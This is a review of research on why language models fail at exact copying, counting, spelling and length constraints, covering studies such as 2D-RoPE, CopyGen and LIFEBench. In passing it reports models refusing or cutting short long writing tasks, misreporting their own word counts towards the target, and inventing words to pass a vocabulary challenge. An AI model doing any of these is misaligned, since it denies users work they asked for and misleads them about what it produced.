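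### Decimal constants in code

*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models copy numbers whose digits follow no pattern, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. Eleven open models, with between 3 billion and 236 billion parameters, were given lists of 100, 300 or 500 numbers and had to write Python code that assigns each number to its own variable.

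Each model ran about 200 times at each length. Half the prompts asked only for the variables, and the other half also asked for their sum. A run counted as perfect if every number appeared somewhere in the code, digit for digit. The checker ignored order and extra numbers, so it was a little more lenient than one requiring an exact match.

With 100 numbers, 41% of the runs were perfect, but no model scored close to that average. OpenAI's gpt-oss model with 120 billion parameters was perfect every time, four others were perfect in between 66% and 99% of their runs, and the remaining six never were. Size was a poor predictor of success, as Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters was perfect in 94.5% of its runs, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 with 236 billion was never perfect.

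The assumption that errors are independent fits some models fairly well and others very poorly. DeepSeek-R1 70B included 97.4% of the numbers on average. If it had missed numbers independently, only about 7% of its lists of 100 would have been complete (0.974¹⁰⁰), but 94.5% were. Its errors were concentrated in a few runs, which omitted nearly half of their numbers on average. If Llama 3.3 70B's errors had been independent, 72% of its runs would have been perfect, which is close to the actual 66.5%.

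In 4,400 attempts, no model produced a perfect list of 300 or 500 numbers. Haque and colleagues conclude that accuracy per number falls as the list grows. The larger gpt-oss model's results seem to support this. It made no mistakes in about 20,000 numbers when the lists were short. At an error rate low enough to make that likely, about 95% or more of its 300-number lists would be perfect, but none were, and on average they included only 74% of the numbers.

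However, part of the drop may have come from answers being cut off rather than from copying errors. The model's best run included 269 of 300 numbers, and its best run on the longer lists included 271 of 500. The smaller gpt-oss model peaked at 265 and 259. If something cut the answers off after roughly 270 numbers, no list of 300 could have been complete. Haque and colleagues suspect such a limit but say they can't prove it without the lengths of the raw outputs.

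In 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 57% of those with 500, the output contained none of the numbers, which a limit on output length doesn't explain. The smaller gpt-oss model included 214 of 300 numbers in its median run, but none in a quarter of its runs. Software may have cut the prompts short before they reached the model, or the model may have lost track of the long task, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

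It is stronger as evidence about the practical risk. Code with 30 missing constants usually still runs, and a reviewer is unlikely to compare hundreds of 28-digit numbers by eye. A model that copies perfectly 94.5% of the time and loses half the data in the other runs is in some ways more dangerous than one that always fails, because a few successful trials could lead people to think they don't need to check.

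### Reasoning settings and tools

Most of the runs on frontier models allowed little or no reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Wen and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Not specified | None; medium |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not specified | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | Low; medium |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | Off |
| Qwen | Off (Qwen3.6 Plus) | Off (Qwen3.5) |

Neither test used a high reasoning-effort setting, so the scores may understate what the models can do. With more reasoning, a model could number the symbols as it goes to make each position distinct, or compare a draft with the source. The scores are a better guide to everyday use, where few people would expect a model to need long reasoning to repeat a string.

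The models also had no code tools. Such tools help only when the model doesn't have to retype the text, as when the text is in a file that one command can copy perfectly at any length. If the text exists only in the prompt, the model has to type it into its program first, which is the task it was failing at. Haque and colleagues recommend having a program load the data it needs from a separate file. If the numbers must appear in the code itself, they suggest automatically checking how many there are, or checking a checksum, a short value computed from the whole text that almost always changes if any character does.

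Every model in the table was available by mid-June 2026, so these results don't cover the models released since September.

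## Why exact copying fails, and two proposed repairs

A model that copies a text has to find its place in the source again before each token. Wen and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. A position-based copier computes the position *k* of the next item and fetches item *k* from the source. A context-based copier finds where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the source and writes the token that follows them.

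Both methods can copy a random string such as "qmxtbz". Suppose the model has written "qmx". If it copies by position, it writes the fourth letter of the source, "t". If it copies by context, using the last two letters, it finds the only "mx" in the source and writes the letter that follows, which is also "t". The model stops after "bz" because nothing follows it in the source.

Copying by position still works for "abababab", since item 4 is "b" and there is no item 9, but copying by context fails. The pair "ab" occurs four times in the source, followed three times by "a" and once by nothing. A context-based copier therefore has the same evidence about whether to stop after two, four, six and eight letters. If it always picks the more common continuation, it never stops. If it picks one of the four occurrences at random each time, it stops after exactly eight letters about 11% of the time.

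The copier can also write wrong letters when a string is almost regular. In "ababaabab", the pair "ba" comes before a "b" twice and before an "a" once, so the last two letters don't determine when to write the double "a". A longer context helps only if it is longer than any stretch that occurs twice. In a string of 300 "b"s, the first 299 letters are the same as the last 299, so the context would have to cover the whole string.

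### How a transformer finds a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer passes its tokens through a stack of layers, and components called attention heads move information between tokens in each layer. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and two more lists, a key and a value, for that token and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. If almost all the weight falls on one token, the head has in effect fetched that token.

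These scores don't depend on word order unless the model adds information about position. Most current models do this with rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The score for two tokens then depends on the tokens and the distance between them, but not on where the pair appears in the text. This property, called shift invariance, makes it easy for a head to learn a rule like "fetch the token five places back".

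Two attention heads in successive layers can match the current context to earlier text. The first head records which token came before each token. The second finds a token whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and retrieves it. If the current token is "x" and "xt" occurs earlier in the text, the second head retrieves "t". Researchers call this mechanism an induction head, and it can match several tokens at once if each record covers more of the preceding tokens.

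In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) built a two-layer transformer on this principle and proved a bound on its copying errors. If it matches *n* tokens at a time, its error rate is below the probability that the source contains the same *n* tokens twice. For a random string of *L* tokens from an alphabet of *D*, that probability is less than *L*²/*D*ⁿ. With 1,000 random lowercase letters, the bound is about 8% when *n* is 5 and 0.0005% when *n* is 8. With only two symbols, the bound is 95% when *n* is 20 and 0.1% when *n* is 30. The theorem gives no guarantee for periodic strings, because they are certain to contain repeats.

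The transformers that Jelassi and colleagues trained, each with about 160 million parameters, also failed to copy strings in which a long enough stretch appeared twice. They were still far better at copying than models that compress everything they read into a fixed-size memory. Such models can't reproduce a string that contains more information than their memory can hold, and in these experiments they needed about 100 times as many training examples to learn to copy.

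### Why position is hard to use

Copying by position would avoid these errors, but it fits badly with RoPE. If a string of *n* tokens is followed by three separator tokens and then the copy, the next token to copy is always *n* + 2 places behind the last token written. A head that always attends 102 places back therefore copies 100-token strings correctly but fails at every other length.

Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer with shift-invariant positions can copy every binary string of up to five symbols. In a single layer, each input token pushes the prediction towards 0 or 1. The strength of the push depends only on the token, its distance from the last token, and what the last token is. In their proof, they compare four situations where the last token is 0.

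| String to copy | Copied so far | Token 7 places back | Token 5 places back | Correct next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The inputs in the top two rows are otherwise identical. Getting both right requires a 0 at seven places with a 1 at five to push harder towards 0 than the reverse arrangement does. The bottom two rows seem to require the opposite, which would be a contradiction.

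The printed proof, though, ignores that the inputs in the bottom two rows also differ in the part already copied, "10" against "00". The contradiction follows only with an extra assumption, for instance that a 0 in the copy pushes towards 0 at least as strongly as a 1 in the same place. This gap matters little because current large models have dozens of layers.

Wen and colleagues' more important result is a proof that a two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy binary strings by position. The first layer computes each source token's distance from markers just before the source, and each copied token's distance from the separators just before the copy. It represents each distance by mixing information from two neighboring markers or separators in proportions that change slightly with distance. The second layer then fetches the source token whose mixture corresponds to the next item to copy.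 Neither distance depends on the length of the source, so the lookup no longer does either. There is still a maximum length, because the mixtures for adjacent positions are nearly alike and the model needs large weights to distinguish them.

This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Wen and colleagues conclude that training, and not just a lack of expressive power, keeps models from copying by position. To see which method models learn, they trained small transformers from scratch on binary strings of up to 100 symbols. When both symbols were equally likely in the training strings, the models learned to copy such strings perfectly but did poorly on strings dominated by one symbol. Matching context was enough to copy the training strings, so the models could succeed without learning another method.

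Wen and colleagues then trained models on strings in which the share of one symbol varied from 5% to 95%. These models copied every kind of test string almost perfectly, but only up to roughly the lengths they had trained on. All four standard ways of encoding position that the researchers tried had this limit.

### What the attention patterns show

Wen and colleagues trained a very small model of this kind, with two heads in its first layer and one in its second, on strings of up to 100 symbols. They then plotted its attention weights to see how it copies. One pattern in the first layer puts weight on the markers around the string, as a model would if it were measuring positions. Another puts weight on tokens at a fixed distance, which is typical of an induction head.

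The second-layer head should attend only to the source token that comes next. When the model miscopied a string of 100 symbols, the head also attended to wrong tokens nearby, at regular intervals. On a string longer than any in training, the attention pattern on the markers broke down once the copy passed the trained length. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model combines position tracking, which fails on longer strings, with matching, which fails on repetitive ones.

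This is reasonable evidence about the small model, though Wen and colleagues only observed the weights. Disabling each pattern and measuring the effect on the copy would have been a stronger test.

This evidence is much weaker for frontier models, which have many more heads and learned to copy from ordinary text and code. None of the attention maps come from those models. But frontier models fail in the same two ways. They copy less accurately as strings get longer and, at a fixed length, as strings get more repetitive. Context matching predicts the effect of repetition, and a copier that used only position would have no obvious reason to show it, so frontier models probably rely heavily on matching. The evidence that they track position inaccurately is weaker, because a constant risk of error per token would also make longer copies fail more often. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the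 failure of multi-layer RoPE models lacks a thorough theoretical explanation.

### Knowing when to stop

Copying a string of identical letters tests only whether a model stops at the right length. Guo and colleagues point out that an attention head outputs a weighted average of values, and that 300 "b"s all supply the same value. RoPE can shift weight from one "b" to another, but this doesn't change the average. The head's output can carry information about length only through the weight on other tokens, such as the markers around the string.

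Guo and colleagues prove that some transformers eventually lose even this information. Their theorem covers models with no information about position, and models whose only such information is an adjustment to the attention scores that stops changing beyond some distance. The proof relies on rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so repeatedly adding the same amount to a total eventually stops changing it. For example, in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, 256 + 1 gives 256.

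If a head adds up its weights one at a time in this way, one more "b" eventually makes no difference to its output, and making the model wider doesn't prevent this. A model that correctly writes the last "b" then makes the same prediction again and keeps writing "b" until it reaches its length limit.

The theorem doesn't explain why Qwen3.5 answered a request for 300 "b"s with nearly 80,000, although the failure is similar. The proof doesn't cover RoPE. It also guarantees failure only at very long run lengths, about 65,000 tokens per layer for 16-bit numbers, though a model could fail much sooner.

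Experiments show that RoPE models have trouble stopping too. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer models on strings of up to 2,000 letters, including many repetitive ones. Near that length, the RoPE models copied 97% of random strings but only 26% of single-letter strings, with large differences between the three training runs. The four other standard encodings did no better on single-letter strings.

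A smaller design with two layers did learn to stop. Its heads attach position to the values, where averaging can't hide it. Four heads track a token's distance from the last marker as the remainder after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13 respectively. A distance of 100, for example, gives the remainders 0, 2, 1 and 9. Together, the four remainders uniquely identify every distance below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005.

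After training on strings of up to 2,000 letters, this model copied perfectly up to that length and with about 98% accuracy or better up to 5,000. At 5,008 letters, its accuracy on random strings was 0.35%. Two distances that differ by 5,005 have the same remainders, so the drop is good evidence that the model was using the remainders.

In a control experiment, Guo and colleagues applied the same four periods to the queries and keys, where RoPE acts. On strings of 2,000 identical letters, the resulting model predicted every letter correctly but never the end marker. They haven't yet tested the successful design on ordinary language.

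### 2D-RoPE: giving each token a row and a column

Wen and colleagues propose to remove the length from the problem by treating text as a grid. In their 2D-RoPE, each token has a row number and a column number. The column goes up by one with each token, and a line break starts a new row at column 0. Here is a prompt with a short string and its copy:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
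|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | Input | : | a | b | a | b |
| Row 1 | Output | : | a | b | a | b |

The next token to copy is always one row up and one column to the right of the last token written, however long the string is. To let an attention head use this fixed offset, 2D-RoPE rotates half of each query and key according to the row and the other half according to the column. One layer is then enough to copy by position.

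Wen and colleagues trained small models of this kind on strings of up to 100 symbols. One-layer models then copied strings more than 1,000 times longer without error, and 12-layer models copied strings 100 times the training length.

Wen and colleagues also tested 2D-RoPE in language models, pretraining pairs of models that differed only in how they encode position. The largest models had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 28 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned each model on 200,000 examples of copying binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table shows how often the largest models exactly copied strings that contained more of one symbol than the other.

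| Length of string | RoPE | 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1K tokens | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2K tokens | 26.8% | 100% |
| 4K tokens | 0% | 92.0% |
| 8K tokens | 0% | 61.8% |

The advantage was smaller in smaller models. A 2D-RoPE model with 730 million parameters, trained on 15 billion tokens, scored 74.6% at 2K tokens and 12.8% at 4K. The new encoding seems to do little harm on other tasks. On common-sense tests, the largest 2D-RoPE model averaged 46.8% and the matching RoPE model 45.9%. At 350 million parameters, RoPE was ahead by one point.

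It is less clear how well the skill transfers to nested strings, which were not part of the fine-tuning. For the largest 2D-RoPE model at 8K tokens, the main results give 87.3%, but the appendix gives 1.8% for what should be the same model and settings. The figures in the table above are the same in the main results and the appendix.

Wen and colleagues also show 2D-RoPE models doing better than GPT-5.5 and other frontier models. But they had fine-tuned the 2D-RoPE models for copying, so RoPE models with the same fine-tuning are the fairer comparison.

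2D-RoPE also depends on line breaks. It lost most of its advantage when Wen and colleagues separated the string from its copy with an asterisk instead. A variant called Auto-2D-RoPE, which learns from the text when to start a new row, still worked with the asterisk, but they have not yet scaled it up to practical language-model training.

Multi-line texts raise another problem. The strings in these tests fit on one line, so the source is always one row up. In a copy of a 20-line contract clause, each source token would be about 20 rows up, so the distance would again depend on the length of the source, now in lines.

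### CopyGen: controlling the copy from outside

Wen and colleagues had to pretrain new models to test 2D-RoPE. CopyGen, which Zhang and colleagues introduce in *When Copying Is Hard*, works with an existing model without changing its weights. It changes decoding, the stage at which software turns the model's scores into text, and uses three small trained components to determine when to copy, how far to copy and when to stop.

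At each step, CopyGen finds the longest ending of the output so far that also occurs word for word in the source. If the match is too short, the model generates its next token as usual. Otherwise, a component uses the match's length and the model's internal state to decide whether to start copying.

If it does, another component proposes how many tokens to copy. The proposal is allowed to be too long, because the last step can shorten it. With Qwen3-8B on scientific articles, the median proposal was 197 tokens and the median accepted copy was 140.

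CopyGen then runs the proposed tokens through the model and calculates a margin for each, which is the model's score for the source token minus its score for the best alternative. Zhang and colleagues found that tokens inside a correct copy usually have large positive margins. Most errors occur near zero, where the correct token scores slightly below an alternative, or where copying past the end scores slightly above stopping. The third component adjusts each margin up or down, and CopyGen accepts tokens until it reaches one whose adjusted margin is zero or below.

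In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" while copying a random key. The margin for the correct token was slightly below zero, and the adjustment raised it enough to prevent the error. A fixed adjustment wouldn't work as well, because some narrow margins need to go up and others down. Adding 1 to every margin raised Qwen3-8B's average on real documents from 58.0% to 59.5%, while the trained component raised it to 72.9%.

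The benchmark has four tasks. Models extract clauses from company contracts into JSON, quote evidence from medical and biological articles, explain and reproduce snippets of Python code, and copy randomly generated private keys. The metric is exact match. The table shows averages over three small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B.

| Task | Model alone | With CopyGen | With fine-tuning | With both |
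|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7% | 23.6% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Articles | 62.3% | 86.4% | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Code | 76.9% | 82.7% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Random keys | 54.5% | 88.4% | 81.3% | 95.7% |
| Average | 51.9% | 70.3% | 91.3% | 95.2% |

CopyGen raises the average by 18.4 points, a relative gain of about 35%. It also makes generation about 15 times faster, because it can emit a long stretch of text in one step. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks raises accuracy much more, to 91.3%, and adding CopyGen to the fine-tuned models raises it another 4 points.

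The jump on contracts from 14% to 95% suggests that copying was not the main difficulty there. A model also has to learn which clause the prompt means, where the clause ends and how to put it into JSON, and it scores zero if it gets any of these wrong. The random keys are a better test of copying. They are also the only task on which CopyGen beats fine-tuning, and they account for nearly all of the improvement from adding CopyGen to the fine-tuned models.

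CopyGen's components need training too, and part of what they learn is specific to the document type. When Zhang and colleagues trained them on two of the three real-document tasks and tested them on the third, only a little over half of the average gain remained. For Qwen3-8B on contracts, the entire 18-point gain disappeared.

CopyGen also reads the model's internal state, so only people who can run the model themselves can use it. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested three other models without CopyGen, but two of them, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are small, cheap models. The strongest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 56% on contracts, so larger models have room to improve on this benchmark, but nobody has shown that CopyGen would help them.

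The benchmark also doesn't include the long, repetitive strings on which frontier models failed. CopyGen finds its place in the source by matching context, so a repetitive source would give it many possible places to continue from. It chooses between them mainly by how many tokens pass the margin test, and the margins come from the same model that has trouble with repetition.

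## Counting, spelling and length constraints

In a copying task, the right answer is in the prompt. But to follow a rule about letters or length, a model has to know how words are spelled or how much it has written, and tokens don't show either directly.

A model may receive "blueberry" as two tokens, "blue" and "berry". It receives a number for each token rather than the letters, so it can count the b's only if it has learned from its training text how those tokens are spelled. Word limits pose a similar problem because some words take one token and others take several, so sixty tokens might be forty words or fifty. The model also has to keep track of the count while generating the text.

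### Does tokenization explain the errors?

An episode in August 2025 suggests that tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens, doesn't fully explain such errors, although people often blame it alone. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, users found that ChatGPT kept answering that there were three b's in "blueberry". OpenAI blamed a fault in the software that chose which version of GPT-5 answered a question, but GPT-5 Chat, one of those versions, made the same mistake when people queried it directly.

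Most other leading models answered the question correctly every time, even without reasoning, although they also process text as tokens. GPT-5 repeated its mistake even when a user spaced out the letters so that each could be its own token. It counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly, but that question had been a running joke for a year, so the answer may well have been in its training data.

The models also differed in what they wrote before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 spelled out the word's nine letters and marked each "b". In one failed attempt, the small open model gpt-oss-20b never spelled the word in its reasoning and guessed that it had one "b". Spelling a word out gives each letter its own token, so the model only has to count a short visible list. Tokenization therefore makes this extra step necessary, and some errors come from skipping it or doing it badly.

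### Building words from seven letters

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) tested spelling with 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. In each puzzle, the solver makes as many words as possible from seven letters, which can be repeated. Each word must have at least four letters and include one particular letter. For example, if the letters are A, G, I, L, N, O and W, and W is required, "wagon" is valid but "along" is not. The average puzzle has 47 solutions.

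The experiment covered five Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, each without reasoning and with reasoning budgets of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The table shows four models at their best budgets. Precision is the share of a model's words that are on the official list, and recall is the share of the official list that the model found.

| Model | Reasoning budget | Precision | Recall | F1 |
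|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16K | 89% | 68% | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16K | 85% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8K | 80% | 23% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4K | 77% | 18% | 0.29 |

The models differ mainly in recall, which measures how thoroughly they search for words. Missing a word doesn't break a rule, so precision is closer to a test of exact constraints. But precision slightly understates how well models follow the rules, because a word can obey all the letter rules and still be missing from the newspaper's hand-picked list.

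Turning reasoning on raised F1 by 0.13 to 0.21 for the Qwen3 models, mostly by removing wrong words. Increasing the token budget from 8,000 to 16,000 raised GPT-5-mini's F1 from 0.68 to 0.76, but the two smallest Qwen3 models hardly changed and the 14-billion-parameter model got worse.

Tuck and Verma also had success rates from about 10,000 human players per puzzle. Words that were hard for people tended to be hard for models, but the correlation was only 0.24 to 0.38. Models often missed some words that were easy for people, such as "data", which about 93% of players found but the models missed 89% of the time. Tuck and Verma suggest that models avoid letter patterns that look improbable, such as the repeated letters in "poop" and "loll", but they did not test this by measuring the probabilities that the models gave these words.

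The 89% also pools all 28 configurations, of which 20 are Qwen3 models that miss most words anyway. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku found "data" at most about 38% of the time, which assumes that the Qwen3 models never found it. Their recall for four-letter words in general was 76% and 69%, so the difficulty is not limited to the weak models. However, Tuck and Verma picked out the most extreme cases among some 2,000 words, and chance alone would produce a few of those.

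### Counting identical items

Every item in a list like "a, a, a, a" is visible to the model, so hidden letters can't explain errors in counting it. In May 2026, Dai and Fan tested 126 model variants on such lists in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* and concluded that none was capable of basic counting. Their first version allowed an average error of up to 5%. A revised version, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), requires exact answers, covers 205 models and makes more cautious claims.

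In the revised test, models count items at every length from one upwards. A model's limit is the length beyond which its answers are wrong more often than right. The models had no tools and could produce at most 8,192 tokens per reply. The median limit was 50 items, and Claude Opus 4 had the highest, at 627. Near the limit, accuracy typically dropped from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths about a tenth the size of the limit.

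The median rose slowly, from 27 for models released in 2024 to 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. Some newer models did much worse than their predecessors. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 156, down from 622 for Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 reached 96, down from 174 for GPT-5.4. Repeated runs of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, too little to explain these drops.

How far a model can count the items in a list depends on the symbols used, but hardly at all on the number of tokens per item. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when the a's were separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Dai and Fan tested eleven such variants on 16 models and found that the number of tokens per item explained about 1% of the variation within a model.

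Reasoning made little difference. Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Their explanation is that a written note can't be tied to a place in the list. A model can write "thirty so far", but nothing distinguishes the thirtieth "a" from the thirty-first, so it can't find where to resume. Copying a repetitive string poses the same problem.

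The difficulty mostly disappears when the items differ. Claude Sonnet 5 kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions without a mistake, though it could count no more than 89 identical items. The words of a paragraph also differ, so a model can number them as it drafts. The benchmark is therefore good evidence of how well models count things that look alike, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can write a forty-word paragraph.

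### Writing to a given length

To test length control, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, combined 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese with ten target lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese). They asked models for exactly, at most or at least the target length. The table shows the average error of five models on the exact-length tasks, as a percentage of the target.

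| Model | 16 words | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 16% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 10% | 15% | 57% | 37% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 24% | 10% | 15% | 32% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 131% | 21% | 9% | 15% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14% | 21% | 18% | 10% | 65% | 85% |

OpenAI's o3-mini was by far the best of the 26 models. Its error at 16 words was 1%, or about a sixth of a word, so even allowing for rounding, at least three-quarters of its answers must have had exactly 16 words. At 1,024 words, its error was 8%, or about 80 words, which is fine for most readers but would usually fail an exact check.

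Claude's large average errors at 16 words are misleading because a few very long answers can dominate them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compute a score from 0 to 100 that limits the effect of outliers. The score is 100·e⁵ᵈ for an answer that is too short and 100·e⁻²ᵈ for one that is too long, where *d* is the error as a fraction of the target (negative for short answers). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.5 at 16 words without reasoning, the score it would get if every answer were about 27% too long.

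When asked for long texts, models usually fail by stopping far too early. GPT-4o mini's 85% error at a target of 8,192 words corresponds to a text of about 1,200 words, although its output limit of 16,384 tokens allowed much more. At that target, more than 10% of answers on average used what Zhang and colleagues call lazy strategies, such as ending early or refusing the task.

The models also reported their own output length inaccurately. When Zhang and colleagues asked them to add a word count to each answer, the counts tended to err towards the target. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported the requested length even when its text was longer or shorter. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) reports that three small open models made larger errors in estimating their output length as the output grew, but it measured absolute errors, which would grow even if a model were always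 off by the same percentage. More informatively, Llama 3.1 8B estimated word counts better than token counts and also kept to word limits better than token limits.

These length tests mostly cover small models or models from early 2025. *MA-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence on newer models. It tests planning by having models write briefs, usually under a length cap. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words without the cap and 2,333 with it. All 50 of its capped briefs were within about 8% of that lower average, and none needed truncating. Claude Opus 5 averaged 3,654 words under the cap, and 27 of its 30 briefs needed truncating.

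Staying under a cap is easier than hitting a target, but GPT-6 Astra kept texts of over 2,000 words within a narrow range. Claude Opus 5's longest brief had 7,069 words, too many for a small miscount to explain. A tendency to write at length seems a likelier cause, especially since the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 never exceeded the cap.

### One writing challenge from 2024 to 2026

*LLM Challenge*, by the writer Gwern, records how successive models handle a single vocabulary constraint. They must write a sentence using only words that appear in no translation of the Bible, which rules out nearly all common words, including "the" and "with". A model can solve it by reasoning about when words came into use, since translators would have had no use for a recent word like "podcast".

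Kirill Igumenshchev, who posed the challenge, reported that GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all failed. Gwern then tried it on later models and sorted their sentences by hand. These are his counts for seven of them:

| Model | Year | Valid | Questionable | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 2025 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
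| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 2026 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4 often included a common word, such as "while" in "Zoomers microdosed while geocaching." Later models mostly avoided common words, as in GPT-6 Astra's "Microbiologists centrifuge bacteriophages." The earlier models also often wrote about cryptocurrency and gadgets, while some later ones drew on biochemistry or zoology.

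The counts aren't pass rates, because Gwern varied the prompts, didn't record every attempt, and kept only a few sentences from the newest models. The rule is also hard to check exactly, because nobody has a list of every word in every translation. Some models exploited this by inventing words. Gwern listed an invented sentence from o3-pro as valid and a similar one from GPT-5 Pro as bad, so the verdicts depend partly on his taste. The record suggests that a task leading models failed in 2024 had become fairly easy by 2026.

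### Drafting and counting before the answer

Zhang and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet write drafts in its reasoning, count the words and revise. They concluded that this helped somewhat when the target length was short but failed when it was long.

Their scores for exact lengths don't fit that account well. Reasoning raised Claude's average score from 55.4 to 61.3, and its score at 8,192 words from 25.9 to 36.1, but its score at 16 words went from 58.5 to 58.0. Reasoning barely changed Qwen3-32B's average, and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than the standard one. So o3-mini's lead may come as much from its training as from reasoning in general.

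How a model uses its reasoning probably matters more than how long the reasoning is. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) proposes a prompt that makes the model count words as it drafts and then produce a clean version. For a three-sentence recipe, the draft might begin "Mix (1) flour (2), water (3)". This puts the running count in the text, so the model doesn't have to track it internally.

Numbering every word works best for short texts, because it makes the draft several times longer and the model must then copy the text exactly, leaving out the numbers. For an 8,000-word story, planning sections of a few hundred words and tracking their total would be more practical.

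### Running code to check a draft

A model with access to code can count exactly. For instance, if a draft must have 40 words and a program counts 43, the model can cut three and run the check again. It still has to choose sensibly which words to cut.

A program that a model uses to check its draft has to define a word the same way as the benchmark's checker, or the draft can pass the first check and fail the second. The model must also write out the draft once in the program and again in its answer, and if the two copies differ, the result may not hold for the answer. A safer system would save the draft to a file, check that file and deliver it unchanged.

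Code is less helpful for counting a long list of identical items if the list exists only in the prompt, because the model must first copy it into the tool. Dai and Fan asked two models to do this, and both made mistakes after a few hundred items, so a program would have counted an inaccurate copy.

Outside tools can also change what a task measures. In Gwern's challenge, o3 could search the web and check whether a word occurs in Bible translations. Gwern considered this outside the spirit of a challenge meant to test reasoning, though a user who only wanted a valid sentence would probably welcome it.

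### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents some mistakes before they happen. At each step, software works out which tokens could lead to a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. The rules often take the form of a grammar, which lists the permitted outputs. This small grammar describes a JSON record for a loaf of bread:

```
record → {"loaf": SIZE, "bake": TIME}
SIZE   → "small" | "large"
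TIME   → "40 minutes" | "1 hour"
```

Suppose the model has reached the value for "loaf" and gives "round" a probability of 60%, "small" 30% and "large" 10%. The grammar doesn't allow "round", so the software removes it and rescales the other two to 75% and 25%. It does the same at every later step and lets the output end only after the closing brace.

Every finished record is then valid JSON with the right fields. But the grammar can't check whether the values are correct, so it would accept 40 minutes for a large loaf that needs an hour.

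Removing tokens one step at a time can also distort how often the model gives each answer. Suppose the model starts the baking time with "40" 60% of the time and with "1" 40% of the time. After "40", it nearly always continues with a range, such as "40 to 50 minutes", and writes plain "40 minutes" only 1% of the time. After "1", it writes "1 hour" 90% of the time. Without constraints, it would write "40 minutes" in 0.6% of cases and "1 hour" in 36%, so "1 hour" is sixty times as likely. With the constraint, the software allows "40" as the first token and then forces "minutes", so the model writes "40 minutes" 60% of the time. Avoiding this distortion requires knowing how likely each beginning is to lead to text that meets the constraint, which can be very hard to compute.

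Other exact constraints can work the same way. To ban the letter "z", the software removes every token that contains it. To produce exactly forty words, it can count the words, prevent the model from ending the text early, and stop it after the fortieth. This guarantees the length, but the last sentence may be cut off.

Dai and Fan's test shows that guaranteeing an answer's format doesn't make the answer correct. They asked for a single whole number and deliberately left the decoder unconstrained. About 8.6% of more than 45,000 replies had some other form, many of them blank because the model had used up its tokens before answering. A grammar that allowed only digits would have fixed most of the remaining format errors, but it wouldn't have made the models count any better.

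### Testing the model or the whole system

A benchmark meant to test the model alone should turn off code tools and constrained decoding, because both let other software do part of the task. Tuck and Verma did not use constrained decoding because they wanted to know whether models could follow the letter rules from instructions alone. A decoder that allowed only the seven letters would have prevented any model from breaking the main rule.

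Reasoning is different because the model produces it itself. A test should allow reasoning at a stated effort, preferably alongside a run without reasoning, since the two runs measure different abilities. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), for example, asks thirteen models to answer in exactly a given number of words and sets GPT-5.5's reasoning effort to none. That measures how well GPT-5.5 controls length as it writes, without drafting and counting first.

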